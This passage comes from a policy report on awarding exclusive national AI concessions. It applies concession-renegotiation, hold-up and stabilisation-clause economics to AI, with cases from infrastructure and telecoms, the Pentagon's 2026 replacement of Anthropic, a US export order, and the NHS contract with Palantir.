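Guasch, Laffont and Straub added elections to their model. A new government can offer the concession holder different terms, but the holder may refuse and keep the old contract, so a lawful change must leave it no worse off. There is also a small chance that the new government breaks the contract. Their examples are closer to breach. In Limeira, Brazil, a mayor refused a price rise that should have been automatic, arguing that an earlier administration had signed an unfair contract. In Tucumán, Argentina, a new government tried in 1995 to limit price rises that its predecessor had accepted, and the water company gave up the concession the following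 year. Officials in Pernambuco, Brazil, cut road tolls shortly before an election.

Guasch, Laffont and Straub studied 307 transport and water concessions in five countries, 162 of which had been renegotiated. To get closer to cause and effect, they predicted each contract's terms from what other countries were choosing at the time, which the private motives of local officials should not have affected. Price caps made renegotiation more likely whichever side started it, and having a regulator made it less likely. Having a regulator made the most difference where governance was weak and politicians were most likely to seize the company's profits.

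A new government's complaint about an AI concession could lead to stronger or weaker safety requirements. The government might want stricter tests after an accident abroad, or it might have promised voters faster access to new models. An independent regulator would make it harder to speed up access, but it might also delay the stricter tests.

### How often an AI contract would have to reopen

Guasch thinks renegotiation can benefit the public when it deals with something the parties could not have foreseen, but objects to it when a company planned it from the start or uses it to extract money. The cable companies in Zupan's research mostly renegotiated because of events they could not have foreseen.

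Compensation for a new cost is easy to separate from rent in principle. Suppose inspectors find in year four that the holder's models need a new test, costing 10 million a year for the remaining six years. Paying the holder an extra 10 million a year would leave it exactly as well off as before, which is the standard that Guasch, Benitez and colleagues recommend for any change. If it gets 25 million a year, the extra 15 million is rent. In practice, the holder knows what the test costs and the government has to guess. The holder might also have foreseen the need for the test when it bid, and left it out to keep its price down.

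The terms would probably go out of date quickly. Nobody who signed a ten-year contract in 2025 could have provided for the American government's sudden interventions over new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

If the holder replaces its main model twice a year, and one replacement in four creates a danger that the contract doesn't cover, the parties would have to reopen the safety terms five times in ten years. According to Guasch, a renegotiation often takes three to twelve months and can tie up much of a regulator's staff. They would therefore spend between 15 and 60 of those 120 months negotiating, and some of the talks would outlast the model that prompted them.

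Short contracts avoid much of this. When OpenAI's 27-month agreement with the US federal government ends, the government can change any term while other suppliers are present. But a short contract also leaves the holder with less future profit to lose. If neglect carried a 50 percent chance of losing the right, a holder with 27 months left would need a rent of about 104 million a year to keep up its 100 million of safety work, compared with 33 million for one with ten years left.

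### What the two sides would trade

Renegotiation favours the side that can more easily do without a change. If a holder needs the state's approval to move hospitals to a more expensive model, the state can ask for a new test in return. The state loses this leverage if the original contract lets the holder release any model after a 60-day review. When the state asks for a change because it has learned of a new danger, the holder can demand favourable terms. In AI both situations would come up often, so the state's position depends a good deal on which decisions it kept for itself at the award.

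Both sides have reason to give up safety in such a deal. Suppose the holder's costs rise by 30 million a year and it asks to raise its price from 1,000 million to 1,030 million. If the government agrees, the banks and hospitals will complain. If it refuses, the holder may hint that the next upgrade will be late. The government could instead keep the price the same and quietly excuse the holder from 30 million of safety work, which would leave neither side worse off straight away. If that work, like the extra tests in the earlier example, prevented harm worth five times its cost, the country would lose 150 million a year to avoid a 3 percent price rise.

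No one has data on safety terms in AI concessions because no such concessions exist. The closest parallel in Guasch's figures is investment, which, like safety, costs money now and pays off later. Concession holders won cuts to their investment obligations in 62 percent of renegotiations.

Portugal is a more direct example. Its government was short of money after the financial crisis, and in 2013 it reopened 16 road contracts and forecast savings of 6.6 billion euros, or 22 percent. It reduced shareholders' returns, stopped some construction, and brought engineering standards into line with international and European ones. The old standards may have been needlessly expensive, but the government was willing to save money on technical requirements, and a future government might also look for savings in an AI company's testing schedule.

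Governments sometimes bargain for things other than a low price. Zupan found that American cities had got cable companies to provide free connections for public buildings, community programmes and a share of their income, and that customers paid noticeably higher prices as a result. A mayor can point to those benefits at the next election, but a safety test that finds nothing gives a politician very little to show.

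The usual remedies for opportunistic renegotiation need some adjustment for AI. Guasch suggests that the concession holder pay a large fee to request new terms and get it back only if the request succeeds, which would work for AI as well as for roads. Publishing every request and the reasons for the decision would make it harder to quietly trade safety for price. Colombia and Peru have banned renegotiation for the first few years of a contract. For AI, a blanket ban would lock in the first year's tests until year four or five.

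A better rule might allow renegotiation of the safety terms but not of the concession's price or length. Customers could fund an allowance of, say, 20 million a year for tests that nobody has thought of yet. The allowance would pay for new tests the state ordered, and customers would get back any money left over. The holder could not ask for a longer concession in return for running the tests, and the state would have no reason to cut them to avoid a price rise. Reimbursing only these costs would preserve the holder's incentive to avoid an accident, because it would still lose its income if the service stopped.

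Officials would have to audit the spending and settle arguments about what counted as a new test. Williamson and Victor Goldberg, a fellow critic of franchise bidding, predicted this in 1976, arguing that a contract flexible enough to last would need much of the same administration as regulation. Officials would find the holder's prices hardest to check. If the state paid two excluded developers to run the same tests, and each ran the new test for 4 million, the holder would have trouble charging 10 million for it.

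## Who depends on whom once the system is in use

A government bargains well over safety if it can walk away. It can do so when it first awards the right, because other companies want the concession. A few years later, both sides have spent money and effort that they would waste by ending the arrangement, and the holder will give way only if it would lose more from that than the country would.

### How a choice among many becomes a bargain between two

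Once the system is in use, a government that chose among five bidders has to bargain with one, because each side has invested in things that are worth much less outside the relationship. Williamson, who had followed Oakland's dispute with its cable company, later called this change the "fundamental transformation". Either side can exploit the other's investment to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

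Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated the threat in 1978 with an imaginary printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers running costs and $4,000 pays off the press. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will accept because nobody else would pay more. An owner who sees this coming may never install the press, so Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected firms in this position to merge or sign long contracts.

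In the running example, suppose the concession holder spends 300 million upfront on a local data centre, security-cleared staff and links to hospital databases, and could recover 100 million of it elsewhere. The other 200 million comes to 20 million a year over ten years. Ignoring interest, the government could push the price down from 1,000 million a year to about 980 million before the holder would do better by leaving.

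The hospitals and banks have also invested in the system. Suppose that moving them to another supplier would cost 500 million in new software, retraining and disruption, and that a rival would also charge 1,000 million a year. With five years left, the cost of moving comes to 100 million a year, so the holder could raise its price to almost 1,100 million before switching would save money. The two sides could agree on any price between 980 and 1,100 million, and most of that range favours the holder because it is above the current price.

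The range narrows if the state is certain to change supplier when the term ends. It must then pay the 500 million anyway, so leaving five years early only brings the payment forward. At an interest rate of 10 percent, paying early costs about 190 million, or 38 million for each of those years. A government that regularly changes suppliers therefore has a stronger bargaining position than one that always renews, even in years when it has no plan to switch.

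### Mines, pipelines and models

In the early 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon described how hold-up works between countries and foreign companies. Before a mine or pipeline is built, the country wants capital and expertise and the company may find nothing, so the company gets generous terms. Once it is built, the company can't move it, the early risk has passed and local officials have learned the business. The government then raises taxes, demands a share or takes over. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become outdated as bargaining power shifts to the state.

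An AI company's investments in a country look less like a mine. The times in this table are rough judgements, based partly on the Pentagon and NHS cases described below.

| Commitment | Who made it | If the two sides part |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre on national soil | Holder | The building stays, but the holder can rent it out or ship the chips abroad within months |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Holder | The holder can serve them from another country, or stop serving them, within a day |
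| Security clearances | Both | They have little value elsewhere, and a newcomer may need months to get its own |
| Records and other data | State | They can move in weeks if the contract guarantees export in a usable format |
| Software and routines built around the service | State | Changing the model takes months, and changing the platform around it can take years |
| Trained staff | State | Most of their skills carry over to another model, but fewer carry over to a new platform |

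The holder's most valuable asset, the model, never has to be in the country. The holder also supplies a new model every few months, whereas a mining company has little new to offer once the mine works. Meanwhile, the hospitals keep building around the service. For most countries, the bargain would therefore shift in the company's favour over time, the reverse of Vernon's pattern.

The exception is the company's home country. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, most of their staff and much of their business in the United States, and can't easily move them. Their position with the American government is therefore more like a mining company's, and in 2026 the government treated Anthropic much as Vernon would have predicted.

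### How the Pentagon replaced its only classified supplier

In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company able to run its models on classified American networks, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's ban on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

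The Pentagon reopened those terms within six months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account on a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei of Anthropic and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Fried says the government had previously used that label only for firms suspected of ties to foreign adversaries.

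Each side feared that the other would exploit its dependence. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's weights and safeguards. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei said that the company was discussing a smooth handover and did not want soldiers to lose important tools during combat.

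Michael's fear of depending on one supplier was reasonable in general, but the government could threaten Anthropic with much more than the loss of the contract. Besides the ban across federal agencies, Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The company says the supply chain label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If that is roughly right, the penalty was many times the value of the contract in dispute.

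Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract nevertheless lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Its ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

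The wording therefore adds little to existing rules, although OpenAI argues that it locks in those rules as they stood at signing, so a later government could not loosen them for this system. The company relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud and not on weapons or other devices in the field, its own safety software filters their use, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. On 2 March, after a backlash, the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI believes its contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's did.

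OpenAI kept full control of its safety software, so the Pentagon still depends on a supplier that can change how the system behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic also ruled out much the same uses. The Pentagon seems to have mainly gained more say over whether a use is acceptable, because it can now point to the law, whereas Anthropic had ruled out two uses even if they were legal.

### Seven months to change the model

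On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 2 September. Claude was hard to remove at first. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that soon after the ban the military was still using it against Iran through Maven, a targeting and intelligence system built by Palantir. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

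*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Michael in mid-September as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including all of the work on Maven. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The change happened during a war and took about seven months from the ban, a month longer than planned.

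Michael told Vincent that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a comparison of how well the work went before and after. He also admitted that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. The agreements the Pentagon announced with eight companies in May were partly a correction of that mistake.

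The Pentagon had only one supplier on its classified networks, as a state with an exclusive concession would, but it was able to replace that supplier because rivals already had comparable models and wanted the work. Similarly, in Guasch's infrastructure figures, industries with alternative suppliers renegotiated far less. A concession in one country would leave those rivals in business elsewhere, so the state could still turn to them, though only after a changeover.

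Palantir kept its role throughout. The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven without replacing Maven, so the analysts kept the same screens, data and routines. A government that gave one company both the model and the platform around it would have to replace both to change supplier.

### What the courts allowed

The government had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each label in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under the ruling the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy from someone else, but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing.

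On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law it applied covers the risk that someone could "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Anthropic's lack of a kill switch didn't matter to the majority, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". This reasoning would apply to any frontier developer. By the same reasoning, keeping a copy of the model's weights, the obvious defence against a cut-off, wouldn't solve the problem, because the copy would keep running but would soon be out of date.

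The majority thought that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the law was aimed at deceptive or subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

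On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

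If the September ruling stands, an American supplier faces a credible threat of losing far more than one contract. In the rent condition, such a threat raises p, the chance that the holder loses its right if it neglects safety. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction, not for neglecting safety, so it raised the penalty for refusing the government, whatever the government wanted.

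### The export order of June 2026

The American government soon used its power over Anthropic again, this time through the Commerce Department's export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter a version for the public with weaker hacking abilities. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

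According to Fried, Anthropic argued that the problem behind the order was narrow, resembled problems already found in other companies' models, and didn't justify withdrawing a product used by millions. The government published no technical explanation. It lifted the controls some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let officials examine future models before release.

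European officials took the suspension as a warning about dependence. A French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch". A country considering a concession cannot prevent this kind of hold-up through its contract with the holder. If a European state had granted Anthropic a concession to serve its hospitals and banks and moved them to Fable 5 in the first days, the service would have stopped overnight on the orders of a government that was not a party to the contract. Having the holder's data centre on its own soil would not have helped the state, because the order covered access by foreigners wherever the computers were.

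A state could reduce the danger by keeping the previous model available for a fixed period after each upgrade. This costs little but would fail if an order also covered the developer's older models. The state could instead require a reserve supplier from a different country, which is safer but limits the exclusivity the holder paid for.

### When bargaining power is safety leverage

Between February and June, the US government pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop a restriction, while the Commerce Department withheld its approval until Anthropic reportedly strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic depended heavily on the state in both cases, but only the Commerce Department used that dependence to push it towards more care.

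Some people would deny that the Pentagon was acting against safety. Fried argues that the dispute was about who should decide. Terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, different companies might interpret them differently during an operation, and democracies normally leave such judgements to legislatures, courts and commanders. On this view, a private veto could itself be dangerous, because people might die if a model stopped working at the wrong moment.

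Anthropic set one of its limits for a safety reason. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. It objected to mass surveillance because of people's rights. Even if an elected government should have the last word on both, its bargaining power did not make the supplier more careful. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the business, the Pentagon changed suppliers, and every other developer could see what it would lose by refusing.

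A concession would sharpen this conflict, because the state would be both the holder's largest customer and the judge of its safety work. The health ministry wants new features quickly, few interruptions and a low price. If it also enforces the safety terms, it will be tempted to use its power over the holder to get those things first. In the American cases, the buyer and the controller were at least different departments. A government that wants a concession to improve safety should probably give the power to stop a release to an agency that does not use the service.

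### The health service that could not leave in four months

In England the dependence runs the other way. The Federated Data Platform links information such as waiting lists and operating theatre schedules across the National Health Service (NHS). Palantir supplies it under a procurement contract, not a concession, and it is closer to ordinary data software than to frontier AI. But it is built into hospital operations, much as an AI system supplied under a concession would be.

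According to Digital Health, Palantir offered its Foundry software to the NHS for £1 in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A contract for about £1 million followed in July and a two-year deal for £23 million in December. In June 2023 NHS England, the body that runs the service, published a 12-month contract to cover the move from Foundry to whichever platform won the coming competition. A consortium led by Palantir won it in November, with a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The new contract covers far more work than the old ones, so the rise from £1 is not a measure of hold-up, but it suggests what American agencies may face when the $1 offers they accepted in 2025 run out.

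On paper the NHS protected itself well. NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists these terms:

- NHS England committed itself to only three years, to March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice, to March 2031.
- It can export its data at any time, and the contract covers moving the data and services to another supplier.
- It owns the common data structure that it paid for, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry.
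- It can take control of the service in an extreme event.
- Its own staff run and develop many of the national products, and other companies can sell applications for the platform.

Under its *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), NHS England has to give Palantir at least 90 days' notice before the current term ends if it wants to extend the contract, so ministers had to decide by December 2026. Powell's briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026), notes that two parliamentary committees had recommended against extending. Critics worried about Palantir's values, the strength of the evidence of benefits, and being unable to leave the company.

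On 16 November the government extended the contract to March 2029, saying it needed to protect continuity of care, according to *Palantir and the NHS* by the campaign group EveryDoctor. A review had found that it was "not practical" to replace Palantir within four months, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026). Hegarty, writing for the legal campaign group Foxglove, objected that the contract obliges Palantir to keep helping for up to 24 months after it ends. If that is right, ministers did not need a successor ready by March 2027, but they would have had to end the contract before choosing one, which governments rarely dare to do with hospitals.

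The extension may also have happened because the health service was satisfied with the platform, which in July 2025 was one of the 14 percent of major government projects rated "green". An outsider can't tell whether a customer stays because the service is good or because leaving is too hard, and ministers may not be sure themselves.

*UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government plans to start a new tender in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. If the tender starts on 1 July, it will finish around the end of 2028, leaving three months to move up to 240 NHS organisations before the extension ends in March 2029. If it starts after September, it will still be running when the extension ends. To give ministers a real choice in March 2027, a tender would have had to start by September 2025, and even then there would have been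 no time left for the move. The exit clause required only 90 days, but nobody had begun the preparation needed to use it, which would have taken at least a year and a half.

James Frith, the health minister, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS must avoid being locked into any single technology. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again, which will affect how the company behaves until 2029. If it can bid, it has a reason to protect its chances of winning another contract. If the government bars it, only its reputation with other customers will discourage it from cutting corners, as in the final year of a concession. Palantir welcomed the decision and said it would invest more in Britain over the two years, which suggests that it expects to compete for further contracts.

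### How much neglect a dependent state will put up with

The price of leaving also sets how much safety work a holder can skip. Suppose the government can see the neglect and that a rival would do the work properly at the same price. Let K be the cost of switching, T the years left, h the harm done by each million of skipped safety work, and w the share of that harm that the government counts. Switching is worthwhile only if the holder skips more than

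s = K / (w × h × T)

million a year. In the running example each million of skipped tests leads to 5 million of harm, so h is 5. With five years left, the holder can skip this much, in millions a year, before the state would do better to leave:

| Cost of switching | Government counts all the harm | Government counts a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 100 |
| 250 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 4 | 20 |

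The top right figure equals the holder's entire safety budget. A government might count only a fifth of the harm because most accidents would happen after the next election or would affect people who don't use the service. If switching also cost it 500 million, it would rationally tolerate a holder that did no safety work. Halving the switching cost or doubling the share of the harm that the government counts halves the neglect it would tolerate.

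The calculation leaves out the holder's reputation. Being removed from one country's hospitals would damage its standing with other countries, as Prager's cable surveys suggested, so the holder may stay well within these limits. The calculation also assumes that the state knows whether the holder has been neglectful. A government that only suspects neglect will tolerate more, because it might pay 500 million to replace a company that had been careful.

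Lowering K is therefore safety policy, even though it looks like ordinary purchasing. The Pentagon changed its model in seven months because the platform around it stayed in place, so a state could grant the exclusive right for the model only and own the platform or buy it from someone else. In a health service like the NHS, the state could also pay a second company to serve a few hospitals all the time, so that a possible successor already had clearances, working connections and trained staff. If that cost 30 million a year and cut the cost of switching from 500 million to 250 million, the state would pay 150 million over five years to save 250 million if it ever had to leave. On money alone, the second supplier would be worthwhile only if the chance of having to leave was above 60 percent. The case is much stronger once the government counts the neglect this deters, because at h = 5 an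 extra 10 million a year of safety work prevents 50 million of harm.

The state would have to write an exception allowing a rival in a few hospitals into the concession before awarding it. Bidders who want the concession will accept that condition, but by year four the holder would want compensation for letting a rival in.

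## Changing the safety rules after the right has been sold

A holder could ask for compensation when the state adopts a new safety rule, just as it could when the state lets in a rival. New safety rules would be frequent in frontier AI, so bidders will want a promise that the state won't change the rules at their expense. The stronger the promise, the more they will pay for the right, and the harder it will be for the state to respond to a danger that nobody foresaw.

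### Why investors want fixed rules

A telephone company faces the same kind of hold-up as a mining company. Once its cables are in the ground, a government can please voters by keeping prices too low for the company to recover its costs. A company that expects this won't lay the cables. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and concluded that long-term investment doesn't happen unless something restrains arbitrary government action.

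The restraint can take different forms. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) noted in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* that investment in Britain jumped even though companies had no constitutional protection against changes of policy. Some countries can give their regulators a lot of discretion and still attract investors. Levy and Spiller thought that others may have to adopt inflexible rules to be believed, and that in some countries public ownership may be the only workable choice.

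Jamaica chose inflexible rules. In 1988 it gave the company that became Cable & Wireless Jamaica five exclusive licences, each for 25 years with an option to extend for another 25. It also guaranteed the company an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20 percent. According to *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States* (Lodge and Stirton, 2002), the World Bank used Jamaica as an example of how countries with weak bureaucracies could attract private investment.

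An independent regulator may let a country change its rules without losing investors' trust, because investors may find it easier to accept changes from an official who isn't seeking re-election. In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, Trillas and Montoya studied 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that telephone networks reached more people where regulators were independent both in law and in practice. But this may be because countries that protect their regulators are better governed in general.

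An AI company needs less of this protection than a telephone company because it has much less invested in the country that it couldn't recover if it left. In the running example, the holder's unrecoverable investment is only about 200 million, a fifth of one year's costs. A state that gave it a telephone-style guarantee would give up its freedom to change the safety rules for the sake of a fairly small investment.

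### Freezing the law or paying for changes

Investors often ask for a stabilisation clause, a contract term that shields them from later changes in law or compensates them for the cost. A freezing clause keeps new laws from applying to the project. Under an economic equilibrium clause, the investor must obey new laws, but the state must restore the investor's finances, for instance by raising prices, extending the contract or paying cash. A hybrid clause allows either exemption or compensation.

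Most investment contracts are secret, so evidence about these clauses is scarce. Shemberg (2008), in *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights*, obtained clauses from 76 contracts signed since 1990, mostly through international law firms, and compared members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, with everywhere else:

| Type of clause | OECD countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing, in full or for some subjects | 0 | 12 |
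| Hybrid | 0 | 6 |
| Compensation for every new law | 2 | 25 |
| Compensation for some new laws or only for large losses | 6 | 22 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

In OECD countries, the limited clauses in the fourth row generally compensated the investor only for laws that discriminated against it, and often excluded safety laws even then. Elsewhere, only two of the 22 limited clauses were restricted to discriminatory or arbitrary laws. Many of the others would have made the state pay for an ordinary new law on workplace safety or pollution.

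Shemberg's sample is small and not random, and only eight of the contracts came from OECD countries. None of those eight was for mining, oil or gas, which accounted for most of the freezing clauses. IISD's *Stabilization in investment contracts* notes that clauses in public-private partnerships for water, toll roads and electricity are usually much narrower than those in mining and oil. Shemberg found no reported disputes about new social or environmental laws, so her study is evidence of what the contracts allowed, but not of how often investors used the clauses.

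In 2012 the French company Veolia began an arbitration against Egypt over its contract to collect rubbish in Alexandria, partly because a higher minimum wage had raised its costs. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2018, but Egypt had spent six years defending itself, and a smaller agency might have preferred not to impose new rules on the concession holder.

The OECD approach depends on distinguishing a general law from one aimed at a particular company, which an exclusive right makes difficult. If a country has only one supplier of frontier AI, any rule about frontier AI applies to that supplier alone, and the supplier can argue that the state has singled it out. In the running example, though, households and unregulated businesses can buy from anyone, so the state could make a new rule general in practice by applying it to every developer that sells frontier AI in the country.

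### What it cost to end telephone monopolies early

Many developing countries gave newly privatised telephone companies a period without competitors, usually to get a better price for the company. Wallsten (2004) found that these exclusivity periods were associated with significantly higher sale prices, but also with significantly lower investment in the network and in payphones afterwards. Exclusivity may not have caused all of the shortfall, because governments that needed cash badly may have had other problems that discouraged investment. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a protected company will spend more on safety, because it suggests that the buyers paid for the monopoly profit and then didn't have to work as hard to earn it.

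Some governments later wanted the right back. In Hong Kong, one company's exclusive rights over international calls were due to run until the end of September 2006, but in January 1998 it agreed to surrender them eight and a half years early. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Cash compensation for early termination of exclusive telecommunications licence* (1998) lists the compensation as HK$6.7 billion in cash after tax, up to HK$3.1 billion in royalties that the government would no longer collect, and up to HK$3.4 billion from letting local line charges rise. The total of up to HK$13.2 billion was about three-quarters of the HK$17.1 billion that officials expected customers to save.

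Officials thought that breaking the licence would alarm other licence holders. They also told legislators that ending it on public-interest grounds would still have required compensation, according to the Provisional Legislative Council's *Minutes of joint meeting* (1998). Nobody could check the price afterwards because, as SCMP's *Planning can be based on full picture* pointed out, opening the market made it impossible to tell what the company would have earned as a monopoly.

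Singapore paid twice to change an exclusive right it had granted. In 1992 it gave SingTel a 15-year exclusive right to basic telephone services. In 1996 the communications minister announced in *TAS to Advance the Expiry of S'pore Telecom's Exclusive Licence* (Mah, 1996) that the right would end in 2000 instead of 2007, because technology was making it "less and less meaningful" and harder to enforce. SingTel received S$1.5 billion, which Tech Monitor put at $1,067 million.

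The amount of compensation depended heavily on how a few words were read. In 1993, just before selling SingTel shares to the public, the regulator reserved the right to license other companies from 2002 for services "ancillary and incidental" to their main business. The regulator read this as allowing full competition from 2002, so it was taking away only two years of monopoly. SingTel read it as a small exception. The Singapore High Court's *Info-communications Development Authority of Singapore v Singapore Telecommunications Ltd (No 2)* (2002) describes the bargaining that followed. The regulator began at around S$900 million, and SingTel's advisers calculated as much as S$6.5 billion. Even the regulator's consultants got S$5.4 billion when they used SingTel's reading.

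The regulator warned SingTel that it might drop the negotiations, wait until 2002 and then open the market without paying anything. According to the regulator's notes, SingTel immediately became more conciliatory. The regulator had added a vague power to the licence without paying for it, and that power saved the government several billion dollars, but mostly because SingTel chose not to test it in court.

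Singapore then promised SingTel and a new licensee, StarHub, that they would be the only two companies in the market until April 2002. In January 2000 the government decided to open the market that April. IDA (2000), the new regulator, announced compensation of S$859 million for SingTel and S$1,082 million for StarHub. StarHub had been due to start its service the day the market opened, so it was compensated for competition it had not yet faced. Together the two payments exceeded the S$1.5 billion for the original monopoly, because the government had made a new promise in a fast-changing industry and broken it within two years.

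In Jamaica, the inflexible licences held by Cable & Wireless (C&W) lasted 11 years. The minister responsible later said that the country could open the market only if it "negotiated C&W's agreements away", according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *TT* (2003). On 30 September 1999, about 14 years before the licences were due to expire, the company accepted a three-year phase-out. Gregson (1999), in *Jamaica-C&W agreement to speed liberalization*, wrote that it had won concessions that would keep it dominant until full competition began. Golding, Tennant and Virtue (2011), in *Telecommunications in Jamaica*, add that the deal required the government to pay a "substantial fee", but give no figure.

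Jamaica recovered some money by selling two mobile licences for $92.5 million. The number of mobile lines then rose from 330,000 in March 2001 to just over 1.3 million at the end of 2002, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Challenges to regulating telecommunications in a free market* (2003). Many people had been going without a service they wanted, and the earlier licences had made it expensive for the government to change this.

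In all three places the government was removing the monopoly itself, which is a much bigger change than adding a safety test. The cases are still a useful comparison for AI, because each government had granted a monopoly for longer than it could foresee, and frontier AI now changes faster than telephone technology did in the 1990s.

### When the state earns money from the company it polices

Besides having to pay compensation, a government may leave a holder's terms alone because it earns income from the holder. Hong Kong officials said the government had already received returns worth HK$18.1 billion from the licence. In Singapore, the government was SingTel's largest shareholder while its own agency regulated the company. Both governments eventually ended the monopolies, so such income doesn't always prevent change, but it makes change more expensive for the government.

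American offshore oil is the best-known case in which safety suffered. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, sold drilling rights to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced the safety rules on them. In 1991 it proposed requiring the companies to run formal safety-management programmes. The industry objected, and the programmes stayed voluntary for almost two decades. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an oil spill that lasted 87 days.

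The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had pursued revenue at the expense of safety. The agency also had too few inspectors and too little technical expertise, so money probably wasn't the whole explanation. Within 18 months, the government had split the agency into separate bodies for leasing the seabed, enforcing safety and collecting the money. The government also made safety programmes compulsory for offshore operators.

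The US government has since acquired a financial interest in companies that supply the AI industry. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. The same month, President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. The export deal resembles the offshore oil arrangement more closely, because the government would earn money by allowing sales that it can refuse on security grounds.

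A stake in an AI developer could help a safety regulator if it came with access to the company's internal records and a vote on when to release models. A stake like the one in Intel would bring little of either. If a finance ministry owned a tenth of the concession holder, it would bear a tenth of the profit lost to every delay that the safety regulator ordered.

A state that wants income from a concession can avoid much of this conflict by collecting the money before the term starts. Guasch's proposal to hold the payment in a trust for later governments also works here, because a late release doesn't reduce a government's share. A late release does reduce a government's income from a royalty on the holder's sales or from a shareholding.

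### Promises that American courts will not enforce

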